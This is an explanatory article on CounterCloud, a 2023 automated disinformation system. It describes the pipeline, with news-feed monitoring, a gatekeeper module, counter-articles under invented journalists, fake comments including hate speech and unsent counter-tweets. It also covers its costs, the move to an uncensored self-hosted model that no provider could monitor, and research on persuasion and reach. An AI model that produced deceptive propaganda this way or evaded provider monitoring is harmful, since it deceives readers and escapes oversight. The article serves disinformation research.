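# CounterCloud, the 2023 demonstration of automated AI disinformation

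## What CounterCloud was and how it worked

CounterCloud was an experimental computer system that produced political disinformation automatically. An anonymous developer who goes by Nea Paw built it in the spring of 2023, first on the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT and then on a model the project ran privately. The system collected news articles and tweets and picked out those that clashed with a political line its developer had set. It responded with full news articles under the names of invented journalists and short replies meant for Twitter (now X), all of which it posted to a password-protected website. Nea Paw later explained the project in a narrated video, *CounterCloud - AI powered disinformation experiment*, and most of the public detail about the system comes from that narration.

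Researchers were already discussing the danger. *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI*, published in June 2023, argued that disinformation should count as a cyber threat and described four plausible attack scenarios. Nea Paw thought it was easy, even lazy, to only talk about AI disinformation and wanted to see it "work in the real world", according to the video quoted in Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023). The Debrief's *Inside CounterCloud* first reported the story. Tim Boucher, who is quoted in that article, wrote in *In The Debrief on AI-Powered Disinformation & CounterCloud* that the project was apparently the first proof that someone had automated political argument at scale and with relative ease. He also thought it prudent to assume that intelligence agencies had secretly tried something similar earlier.

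### Terms

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write language. The user gives it a prompt, which contains written instructions and any text to work on, and it produces new text in response. ChatGPT is the most familiar product built on such models. Developers can also connect their own software to the models behind ChatGPT. CounterCloud depended on this kind of connection, which lets a program send prompts and collect the responses without anyone typing.

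Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. Even a sound rebuttal of a propaganda story misleads readers if the reporter who signs it does not exist. This matters for CounterCloud, which spent much of its time answering Russian state media.

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two, one Russian and one Iranian, that used false-front journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messaging. Imitation news sites are also common. University of Toronto Magazine's *The Age of Deception* describes Paperwall, in which people in China run at least 123 websites that impersonate legitimate news outlets and carry pro-Beijing stories. CounterCloud had many of the tools of an influence operation, including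 a news site and fake reporters, but it had no audience.

An open-weight model is a language model that anyone can download and run privately, outside its maker's control. The download includes the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Nea Paw uses the looser term "open-source". When a propagandist uses a model through a company's service, every request passes through the company's computers, and *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) notes that providers can detect and block misuse there. They can't do this when someone runs a private copy. The same paper argues that AI has brought strong propaganda capabilities within reach of small organisations and even individuals with ordinary hardware.

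### Timeline

In the video, Nea Paw gives only a brief self-description, as an analyst and engineer who lives in a country outside the Western intelligence apparatus and was researching online disinformation and influence campaigns at the end of 2022. Work on CounterCloud began in the first week of April 2023. The project had one developer, and by the start of May the system ran by itself. After a trial run, Nea Paw spent another two weeks rebuilding it around an open-weight model.

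The project took two people two months and cost less than $400 a month to run, by Nea Paw's final count. The narration switches between "I" and "we" without identifying the second person or stating when they joined, which may be why some accounts credit one builder and others two.

Wired covered CounterCloud in August, after The Debrief, and Business Insider published a summary on 3 September. On 14 October MJ Banias, a journalist and senior intelligence analyst with Sapper Labs Group, presented the system at the Hackfest security conference in a fifty-minute session, *Hacking Reality* (2023). The system's maker, Nea Paw, stayed anonymous throughout. A University of Toronto Magazine article written after the New Hampshire primary of January 2024 still said the maker had not disclosed their identity.

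### Taking a side

The first version of CounterCloud only contradicted articles, and Nea Paw soon concluded that this was not enough. A program that rebuts whatever it reads will criticise Russia in response to one article and defend it in response to another, so its arguments cancel out. The system needed a goal, which Nea Paw describes as an ideology or set of values. In practice this meant one list of narratives to promote and another to oppose. A narrative here is a general storyline, such as "this government is behind the violence", that many separate news items can support or undermine.

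Nea Paw considered the opposing list perhaps the more important of the two, because disagreeing with someone takes less effort than thinking up a fresh argument. There is also a technical reason, which Nea Paw does not discuss. The language models of early 2023 had no information about that week's news. An opponent's article supplied the topic, the names and the latest events, so the model only had to argue the opposite side.

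CounterCloud could have used any pair of opposed narratives. Nea Paw chose Russia against the United States because Russian state media publish so much that the system had a new article to counter every few minutes. To include work by Western journalists as well, Nea Paw had the system oppose Donald Trump and favour Joe Biden. Protection Group International (PGI), a security firm, reviewed the project in its digest of online threats and described the system's position as pro-US, anti-Russia, pro-Biden and anti-Trump.

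This was probably an easy test. State outlets take a predictable side on most of what they cover, so their articles are easier for software to sort into friendly and hostile than, say, local newspaper articles about a planning dispute.

### From news feed to counter-article

CounterCloud found articles through RSS feeds, the machine-readable lists of new articles that many news sites publish. Nea Paw chose the feeds by hand, picking sources likely to carry material on one side of the dispute or the other. PGI names three of them: the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and the American site The Daily Beast. The Daily Beast often criticises Trump, so it more likely supplied articles to promote than to rebut.

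Suppose a feed delivered a story in which a senior Russian MP blamed the government in Kyiv for terrorist attacks inside Russia. CounterCloud answered a story like this, and the video shows a few seconds of the result. The system fetched the text and passed it to the gatekeeper, the module that decided whether an article was worth answering. Nea Paw's example of an article not worth answering is one reporting the final score of a football match. There is nothing to argue about, and a news site that disputed the score would look ridiculous.

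If the gatekeeper let the article through, the language model received the text with instructions to write a counter-article. In early April, the system did little more than this. Nea Paw supplied the web address of an opposing article, and the program retrieved the text and sent it to ChatGPT. Nea Paw found the rebuttals surprisingly good.

Much of the later work on articles went into making them more varied. The system could counter a story by casting doubt on its accuracy, but it could also invent stories and historical events. It randomly changed the tone, style and structure of each article, because a site whose articles all have the same structure is easier to recognise as machine-written. Nea Paw found it easy to add languages other than English.

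The methods of countering differ considerably in how dishonest they are. The audible part of the item about the Russian MP reports the accusation and then adds that it lacks evidence, as a genuine newspaper might well do. Inventing a historical event, by contrast, is fabrication. Nea Paw lists both techniques but gives no figures for how often the system used each, so it is hard to tell from the video how much of the site's content was false and how much was deceptive mainly about who wrote it.

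The system then created a fake journalist as the counter-article's author, with a name, a biography and a photograph to match the original article's language and most likely place of origin. It reused the original article's picture as the illustration where possible. If that picture had text across it, an AI image service made a new one.

Some articles also came with a sound clip of a newsreader's voice reading a summary, and the item about the Russian MP comes from one of these clips. Others had comments from invented readers. Nea Paw added comments to only some articles, chosen at random, and left many pages without sound or pictures. Real news sites are similarly uneven, and a full set of features on every page might have looked suspicious. Nea Paw also gave CounterCloud an audio jingle for fun.

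The finished article went up on the site without anyone reading it first. The system also promoted articles that agreed with its narratives, but Nea Paw says almost nothing about how this worked, and the video is mostly about rebuttal.

### From tweet to counter-tweet

The website needed visitors to influence anyone, so Nea Paw next looked to Twitter for traffic. Political people used Twitter heavily, and its structure was simple enough for a program to follow.

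CounterCloud used nearly the same method for tweets as for articles. Instead of news feeds, Nea Paw gave it two lists of Twitter accounts, one of users whose tweets usually agreed with the system's ideology and one of users who mostly opposed it. CounterCloud collected tweets from these accounts and put them through the same gatekeeper. When it found a hostile tweet worth answering, it wrote a counter-tweet addressed to that user. It liked or retweeted tweets that fitted the favoured narratives.

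The counter-tweets did not need the features of a newspaper page, and Nea Paw thought they turned out better than the articles. Nea Paw does not say whether the tweets were meant to link to the articles, which would have been the direct way to bring in readers.

CounterCloud displayed its tweets on its own site, as they would have looked on Twitter, but never sent them, so the users it "answered" received nothing.

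### The two test runs

In its first trial, CounterCloud ran on OpenAI's models for three days without human intervention, sorting and answering new articles from its feeds. Nea Paw reports that this cost almost nothing and that the system worked "outstandingly well".

There were also a few missteps, and Nea Paw adjusted the prompts and the "plumbing" (the code that carries text from one part of the system to the next) several times. It is unclear from the narration whether any of those adjustments were made during the three days. Nea Paw was also the one who judged the quality of the content and later estimated that it was convincing 90% of the time.

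Nea Paw then considered redoing the work with an open-weight model. If the model was private, no outside company would see the prompts, and if it was uncensored, it would write whatever its operator wanted without objections or safety messages. Curiosity seems to have played a part as well, since Nea Paw found the idea of an uncensored, customisable AI exciting, but was less enthusiastic about repeating finished work. OpenAI's safety measures were not the reason for considering the change. Nea Paw said there were many ways around them and they had never been much of an obstacle.

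The rebuild was much harder than Nea Paw had expected. Prompts that worked on OpenAI's models did not carry over, so all of them had to be rewritten, as did much of the code connecting the system's parts. In the second trial, the new version ran for two days on the same narratives and sources. Nea Paw judged it almost as good as the original, with ChatGPT slightly ahead, and predicted that the difference would stop mattering within a year.

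Keeping the narratives and sources fixed was sensible because it left the model as the main difference between the two runs. The comparison was still loose, because the news had changed between runs, the prompts were new, and Nea Paw gives no scores for either version.

At least one real operation has since made the same switch. Recorded Future (2025) found evidence that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, no longer relies on Western AI companies to generate its content and instead uses self-hosted, uncensored models based on Meta's open Llama 3.

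### Hate speech and conspiracy theories

With the guardrails gone, Nea Paw tested whether the system could produce outright hate speech. A small change to the instructions was enough to make an uncensored model write large amounts of it. Nea Paw found the results upsetting and calls this a low point of the project. Nea Paw kept the hate speech out of the articles and confined it to one of CounterCloud's seven types of fake reader comments.

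Nea Paw also tried working conspiracy theories into the articles, using what the video calls the five basic types, but later moved these to the comments too. PGI took this as a sign of the technology's limits, writing that the AI struggled to fit hate speech and conspiracy theories seamlessly into news-style articles, but Nea Paw said the conspiracy material worked fine as text and only looked out of place in a newspaper.

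The two readings are closer than they seem, because in both the articles came out looking wrong. But PGI's version goes further than the narration. A conspiracy theory looks out of place in a sober news report whoever writes it, and a human made the editorial decision to move it to the comment section, where readers of real news sites are used to seeing such theories.

### What the public saw

A password protected the website throughout the project, so nobody could come across a CounterCloud article by accident in a search result or a friend's post. Nea Paw was strongly tempted to open the site to the internet to see whether people would engage with it, but held back because Paw considered a live release to be actively spreading propaganda.

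Nea Paw released a video that explains the parts of the system and the order in which they were put together, with samples of the output. Reporters worked from this video. Banias described the architecture in more detail at Hackfest, where the programme entry listed the backend, the use of cloud computing and the gatekeeper as topics. The entry is marked "No" for whether the speaker was releasing a tool.

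## How automatic and how cheap it was

The Debrief called CounterCloud "fully autonomous" in its headline, and Banias billed the Hackfest talk as a journey into "totally autonomous" AI disinformation. Both phrases fit the three-day trial, when nobody had to touch the system. They are less accurate if taken to mean that CounterCloud could run an entire influence operation.

### Degrees of automation

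At the simplest level of automation, a language model only does the writing. A person picks the topic, reads the result and decides what to do with it. CounterCloud worked roughly like this in early April 2023, when Nea Paw was still supplying web addresses by hand.

In automated publishing, software collects material, chooses what to answer, has a model write the answer and posts it. It repeats this cycle without anyone approving individual pieces.

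A closed-loop campaign also measures how its audience responds to its posts and uses the results to decide what to do next. If mocking replies attract more attention than earnest ones, the system writes more mocking replies. If one group of readers ignores its posts, the system tries another group.

CounterCloud published articles automatically, but Nea Paw had chosen the narratives, news feeds and Twitter accounts in advance. The system had no readers, so it had no audience response to measure, and it did not adjust its later articles on its own. The only feedback came from Nea Paw, who judged the output and reworked the prompts.

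CounterCloud's automation was still an advance for 2023. Banias wrote that nearly all AI-based disinformation campaigns at the time needed human interaction and support, and that a system involving fewer people could work much faster.

### A closed loop with a simulated audience

Three years later, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik made a similar claim about another system, IO Factory, in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*. The paper *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

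IO Factory is a simulated social network. Each main experiment had 10,000 simulated users, with 1,000 AI operators posing as ordinary accounts among them. An AI manager, which never posted, received summaries of the campaign's progress and sent the operators private guidance. The researchers specified which belief to change, in which direction, and what the operators could do. Language models did the rest, including work that Nea Paw had done by hand for CounterCloud, such as devising narratives and finding people to engage with.

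The researchers also fixed a sequence of ten phases. The operators first studied the population, drafted narratives and set up their accounts, then began to campaign. In a later phase called laundering, they relayed existing campaign material through other accounts. Towards the end, the manager assessed progress and could send the campaign back to an earlier phase with new guidance.

One campaign was meant to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another to lower trust in public institutions. Olejnik and colleagues ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a baseline run, which had the same users and rules but no operators or manager. They measured a campaign's effect as the difference between the two runs in how far the average belief moved. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132,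 and the second lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

The people whose beliefs moved were software. When a simulated user came across a post, a language model rated the post, and the program calculated the effect from a formula:

change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × user's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence of the rating

Users move towards persuasive posts from trusted accounts because the researchers wrote that rule into the program. In the public-institutions runs, about 90% of processed encounters changed a user's score. The main runs used the same language model, Gemma 4 31B, to write and rate posts, and one account in eleven belonged to the campaign. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

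The manager's summaries also included changes in users' beliefs, an advantage no real propagandist has. Someone running a campaign on X can count likes, replies and clicks, but a reply may come from a person the post only annoyed. The baseline runs had no campaign at all, so they don't measure how much the feedback added. A system that simply kept posting, as CounterCloud did, might have done nearly as well.

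IO Factory is better evidence that a campaign can be automated than that it can influence people. It shows that language models can now carry out every step of a closed-loop campaign without a person choosing each action, something CounterCloud never attempted.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga, published a more alarming account in April. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) reports tests of eight language models. The testers sent each model many prompts for misinformation and other prohibited material, some of them disguised, and counted how often it complied. For misinformation, the rate ranged from 5.75% for Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet to 80% for an open-weight model without its safety training. DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary release, complied with 74.25%. For requests about things like weapons and drugs, the model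 without safety training complied with 74.5% and DeepSeek-R1 with only 30.5%. The comparison is loose because the two models are different, but it fits Nea Paw's experience that safety measures did little to hinder political articles.

Those tests apply only to automated writing. The same publication also has a "walkthrough" of a seven-day closed-loop campaign against a heart medication, aimed at a Reddit forum for people with health anxiety. In this account, emotional posts outperformed analytical ones by three to one, so the system adjusted its mix and reached more than 85,000 people. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia present this as a demonstrated capability, but they do not explain how the campaign was run or say whether the people it reached were real, so it is safer to treat the walkthrough as an illustration.

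### What it cost to run

Nea Paw says in a video that CounterCloud cost under $400 a month to run. Some accounts give a figure of $800, which covers two months at that rate. The system produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day. The developers projected that $4,000 a month would pay for 200 articles a day, enough to counter more than 40 news outlets.

Twenty articles a day comes to 600 in a 30-day month, so $400 works out to about 67 cents an article. The projected 6,000 articles for $4,000 would cost the same per article. In both calculations, the full cost is attributed to the articles and none to the tweets.

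The projection multiplies the original budget and output by ten, so it assumes that costs rise in proportion to output. That is reasonable for AI companies' fees, which are based on the amount of text, but less so for web hosting, since a site with ten times as many articles would hardly cost ten times as much to host.

The $800 can't cover two months of continuous publishing, because the two test runs lasted only five days in total. Presumably it includes development and testing, or Nea Paw multiplied a daily rate to cover both months. At $400 a month, three days would cost $40, which fits the remark that the first trial cost almost nothing.

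Writing the text probably accounted for only a small part of the 67 cents. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) lists the price of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as $0.00006 per token. At that price, a 750-word article would cost about 6 cents. CounterCloud also had to read the original articles, reject the unsuitable ones and produce pictures, sound and comments, but Nea Paw gives no breakdown of the costs.

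### Adding the wages

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses the rate of a Chinese content service as its benchmark for human writers, about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words. At that rate, ten articles a day would cost $4,500 a month. Each CounterCloud article cost less than a twentieth as much as one from the service, not counting the labor of the people who built the system.

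Suppose two engineers each worked full time for two months, at 160 hours a month and $50 an hour. The wage is only an illustration, and the hours are probably too high, since Nea Paw says there was one developer in the first month. The labour comes to $32,000, forty times the reported $800. Each article's cost then depends on how many articles the finished system produces. The table adds a share of the labour to the 67 cents, using 30-day months:

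| Time in operation | 20 articles a day | 200 articles a day |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | $27.33 | $3.33 |
| One year | $5.11 | $1.11 |

CounterCloud would become cheaper than buying articles at $15 each after almost four months at 20 articles a day, or after 11 days at 200 a day.

But $15 is a commercial price, and troll farms may pay their writers less. Musser estimates wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. If an article takes an hour to write, CounterCloud's first-year cost of $5.11 per article falls in the middle of that range. A small operation with low-paid staff would have had little financial reason to build such a system in 2023, but a large one could have quickly recovered the cost of building it.

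### The price of human review

CounterCloud published its articles unread. Musser considered this unlikely for most campaigns with the models of 2023, and expected people to review the drafts before posting them. The paper compares the cost of a short social media post written by a person with the cost of one that a model drafts and a person approves. The second is cheaper when:

(w / αL + IC) / p < w / L

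Here *w* is the hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so *w/L* is the cost of a human-written post. *α* is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one. *IC* is the cost of generating each draft with the model, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable with at most a light edit. Dividing by *p* adds the cost of the drafts the reviewer throws away.

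At the middle of each of Musser's ranges, a person earns $5.47 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour and reviews machine-written drafts six times as fast as that. A human-written post therefore costs about 36 cents. A draft costs about 1 cent to generate and 6 cents to review. If three quarters of the drafts are usable, each finished post costs just over 9 cents.

Musser ran the comparison 10,000 times with random values from the ranges. On average, the model began to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable, but the break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 51%. A highly reliable model cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

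Most of the remaining expense is the reviewer's labour. Leaving the reviewer out reduces the cost in this example from about 7 cents a draft to 1, which makes full automation attractive, but it also lets more mistakes through. If Nea Paw's estimate that 90% of the content was convincing is right, a site publishing 20 articles a day would carry two unconvincing ones. Musser thought this might not matter if the aim was only to distract people. It matters more if the site is meant to pass for a newspaper.

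Moving to a private model gave CounterCloud more privacy and control, but Musser's figures suggest that it saved no money. In one scenario, an operator spends $600 adapting an open-weight model to avoid the occasional account ban from a commercial provider, and recovers that money after roughly 130,000 posts. CounterCloud produced about 70 articles and tweets a day, so it would have needed about five years to break even, not counting two more weeks of work.

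### A propaganda site for $105

By 2024 a person with no technical skill could buy something similar. The Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024) is a first-hand account by a journalist from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation. The journalist paid a developer in Pakistan $80 through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and spent $25 on a web address and hosting. The site was running two days later. It took stories from real news outlets, used ChatGPT to rewrite them and published the results automatically.

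The developer at first ignored the request for a political slant, so the journalist added one by editing the instructions to ChatGPT. The site, called the Buckeye State Press, then supported the Republican candidate for an Ohio Senate seat. Two days later, another small edit switched its support to the Democrat. Like CounterCloud, the site stayed behind a password.

The journalist estimated the running costs at $5 a month for hosting and $3 or less for ChatGPT, for 50 to 100 articles a day. That is about half a cent or less per article, compared with CounterCloud's 67 cents. Much of the difference is probably due to what the site left out. It apparently had nothing like CounterCloud's gatekeeper, so it promoted the Republican in stories about a lottery ticket and a high-school basketball award, and turned one woman's obituary into an endorsement. Many of its articles would have revealed what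 the site was.

The $80 is more informative than the monthly bill because labour was by far CounterCloud's largest cost at any normal wage, and here a buyer got it for less than two hours' wages at the rate assumed above. The developer claimed to have built more than 500 such sites and could spread the original work over all of them. The technology news site 404 Media paid $365.63 in June 2024 for a similar but non-political site that published 53 articles in one day.

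Most of these customers wanted advertising income. Boucher had suggested in 2023 that the financial motive for tools like CounterCloud was clearer in spam and marketing than in politics. He added that someone running one purely for money would probably test different political views and keep whichever earned the most. This would be a simple feedback loop that measures income instead of belief.

### Falling prices and missing costs

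The price of generated text has dropped steeply since CounterCloud. In 2024 Williams and colleagues calculated that 300 articles would cost 30 cents with Google's Gemini, or $9 with an open-weight model on a rented machine. At the Gemini price, an article costs a tenth of a cent, compared with about 6 cents for GPT-4 a year earlier. Part of that sixty-fold drop comes from comparing different models. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's weaker model, already cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4 in 2023, so for an operator content with GPT-3.5, the price only halved.

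Even so, the $4,000 projection was soon out of date. At the Gemini rate, the text for 200 articles a day would have cost about $6 a month in 2024, and prices have kept falling since. Pictures, sound and hosting would add to that, but they seem unlikely to bring the total near $4,000.

Generating text more cheaply does much less to reduce the cost of distributing it. Musser points out that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. CounterCloud avoided this expense because it never sent its tweets. PGI remarked that a public version could easily have earned back its $400 monthly cost from advertising, though it would have needed visitors to do so.

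## Whether its output would have persuaded or reached anyone

Nea Paw estimated that CounterCloud's content was convincing 90% of the time. PGI objected that the developers didn't say what they measured "convincing" against or give any context for the percentage. The developers also named no outside judges. The figure seems to be one person's impression of their own work, after weeks of adjusting the system until the results looked right.

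Even if it is accurate, the 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the system published everything unread. At 20 articles and 50 tweets a day, it would publish seven weak items a day, or about 210 a month. If weak articles were randomly distributed, someone who read seven articles would have a 52% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁷), and a researcher who checked 30 could expect to find three.

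"Convincing" could mean that a text looks human-written, that readers find it credible, that it changes their beliefs, or that it influences the public, which also requires reaching people. A text can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. Readers can believe a journalist wrote an article and still think it is nonsense, and a persuasive article can't influence the public if it is behind a password. CounterCloud tested none of this on an audience, but there is evidence on all of it from similar material.

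### Looking human-written

Williams and colleagues tested whether people in the UK could tell election disinformation written by language models from the same kind of text written by people. They used 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. Each of the 2,340 participants saw 60 items from one model and 60 from humans. The items were news openings, account biographies, tweets and replies. Some accused a member of Parliament of misusing campaign funds, and the rest concerned a false claim that the date of local elections had changed.

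For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled more than half of the items as human on average. Llama 3 did best at 62%, followed by Google's Gemini at 59%. Two models outscored the human writers, so participants must have labelled the human texts as human less than 62% of the time. People looking for machine-written text evidently suspect human writing too, and neither people nor models average anywhere near 90% under those conditions.

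Visitors to a news site aren't usually looking for AI-written text, so CounterCloud's articles might have passed as human-written more easily than the experiment's news items. But those items were two sentences long, and CounterCloud's full articles gave its model far more room to repeat itself or make mistakes. Eleven of the 13 models in the experiment scored highest on tweets or replies, which fits Nea Paw's opinion that CounterCloud's counter-tweets were better than its articles.

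### Seeming credible and changing beliefs

Experiments on credibility have produced conflicting results. Williams and colleagues describe one by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets on subjects such as climate change and vaccine safety were true. They recognised false tweets by humans slightly more often than false tweets by GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model (scores of 0.92 and 0.89). But Bashardoust and colleagues found that readers thought AI-generated fake news was less accurate than fake news by humans.

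*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a preregistered experiment published in 2024, measured how Americans' beliefs were affected by articles from real covert propaganda campaigns and by articles GPT-3 wrote to make the same points. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read the GPT-3 version. The GPT-3 articles therefore raised agreement about five sixths as much as the originals did. GPT-3 was already an old model when Nea Paw built CounterCloud.

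DC Weekly is a closer parallel to CounterCloud. This Russian-backed website posed as an American news outlet and used invented bylines. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what changed when its operators adopted AI in *Generative propaganda*, and Dolan (2025) gives the details in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. The researchers collected nearly 23,000 articles from April to November 2023. At first the site mostly copied from other outlets. From about 20 September it had a language model rewrite their articles, sometimes with instructions to criticise US support for Ukraine or favour Republicans. The researchers could date the change because the operators had accidentally published some of those instructions in the articles. A human reviewer would probably have caught this mistake.

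Daily output more than doubled. To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues asked 880 American adults to read articles about the invasion of Ukraine from before or after the change. Participants rated how much they agreed with each article's thesis and how credible they found the site. Neither rating differed significantly between the two groups of articles.

That result favors the propagandists, since the earlier articles were largely the work of human journalists. But a study of this size could miss a modest decline. As a rough guide, if 440 people in each group answered one yes-or-no question, a gap of less than about seven percentage points would not be statistically significant. Such a study would not have detected the four-point gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda. Wack and colleagues also acknowledge that the operators may have made other changes at the same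 time, and that one campaign may not represent others.

In both experiments, people read an article because researchers asked them to, then said what they thought. Far fewer would have read it through on their own, and some of the agreement had probably worn off a month later. Persuasion would have been harder still on CounterCloud's topics, because most Americans already had a settled opinion of Trump and Biden in 2023, and one article on an unfamiliar site was unlikely to change it.

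Newer experiments mostly test conversations rather than articles. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Talking with a model changed people's opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than reading a short message from it. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of prompt by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

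CounterCloud wrote articles and single replies, and nothing in Nea Paw's account suggests that it could hold a conversation. A better model might not have made it much more persuasive. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier test of political messages from 24 models, in which the larger models were only marginally more persuasive than the smaller ones. A successor that could hold a conversation could change more minds, provided it found people willing to argue with it.

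### How far similar operations spread

OpenAI rates the influence operations it discovers on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories:

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both |
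| 3 | Several social media platforms and several communities |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

These categories describe where content travelled and who picked it up. They do not measure how many people read it, and a high rating is not evidence that the content changed anyone's mind.

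In August 2024 OpenAI shut down an Iranian operation that closely resembled CounterCloud. Its operators used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites posing as progressive and conservative news outlets, along with short comments for social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* rates the operation at the low end of Category 2 and reports no sign that anyone had shared the articles on social media.

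Other campaigns that year did no better. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) covers four networks that posted at least some content about elections, all of which it places in Category 2. None of the four went viral or built a lasting audience. The case in the report that got the most attention on social media and in the press was a hoax about the use of AI.

Another operation, Stop News, used an AI newsreader much like the one in CounterCloud's sound clips. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the operation's YouTube channel had about 1,900 followers and 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. The operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets.

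OpenAI can only report on people who use its models and get caught. Someone running a private model, as CounterCloud did in its second trial, would not appear in OpenAI's figures unless they also used ChatGPT.

### Volume or placement

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two operations that had done much better. It rated the Iranian one Category 4 and the Russian one Category 5, a rating it had never given before. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above Category 2.

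The Russian operators targeted Latin America. In one case, they said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) confirms, citing a Peruvian news report, that one school held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

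The operation earned its high rating from that politician's response, which began with an impersonation, not a flood of articles. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees produced much of its published material themselves. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not accept their claims of success at face value.

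The Iranian operation allows a more direct comparison, because the same people tried both methods. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. They also generated batches of social media comments. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

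Part of that gap comes from the scale itself, since Category 4 means getting into the mainstream media. Follower counts don't show how many people read the articles, and Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some of the placements were also easy to get. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. Still, OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed since 2024. Those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

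An influence operation can look respectable and still reach few people. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a supposed research institute that promoted a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia and claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Most of its posts got few views, and OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3.

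AI also makes it easier to place articles in legitimate outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and co-wrote the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians produce language authentic enough for such outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. Convincing one editor can bring in thousands of readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a Chinese actor used ChatGPT to write anti-American articles in Spanish, and mainstream outlets in Latin America published them. CounterCloud published on its own site and did not pitch to editors.

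### CopyCop and the uses of volume

CopyCop, the Russian network that later moved to self-hosted models, has more in common with CounterCloud than either of the 2026 operations does. In 2024 the news site Indicator described it as a network of 12 websites that used a language model to rewrite articles from various media outlets. The operators prompted the model to use a "cynical tone" and add biased context. Recorded Future, which identified the network, found that its infrastructure had close ties to DC Weekly, so the experiment with DC Weekly's articles is probably the best available evidence of how people respond to CopyCop's writing.

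Much less is known about how many people read it. The 12 sites appeared to be offline by the time Indicator wrote about them. Doppelgänger, a larger Russian network known for imitating Western news sites, had amplified them, so they had not relied on visitors finding them.

Comparing CounterCloud with Russia's Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" that targeted the 2016 US election, supports the case that distribution is the main limit on propaganda. At the agency's height, Williams and colleagues write, about 400 people there produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week. CounterCloud, a project of one or two people, produced 70 articles and tweets a day, or 490 a week, which is about half the agency's output. But the agency's content went out through 470 pages, accounts and groups and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. CounterCloud had none of that distribution. Researchers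 still disagree about what the agency achieved, even with an audience that large.

Generating articles in bulk with AI is more useful to an operator who already has a way to distribute them. After adopting AI, DC Weekly took stories from a wider range of outlets and covered more subjects, including crime and gun violence. This made it look more like a real newspaper, and so a more believable place to plant a false story. In late 2023 it carried a false report that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money. The BBC found that some members of Congress had repeated the claim while debating further aid, though the site's routine articles did not themselves spread it.

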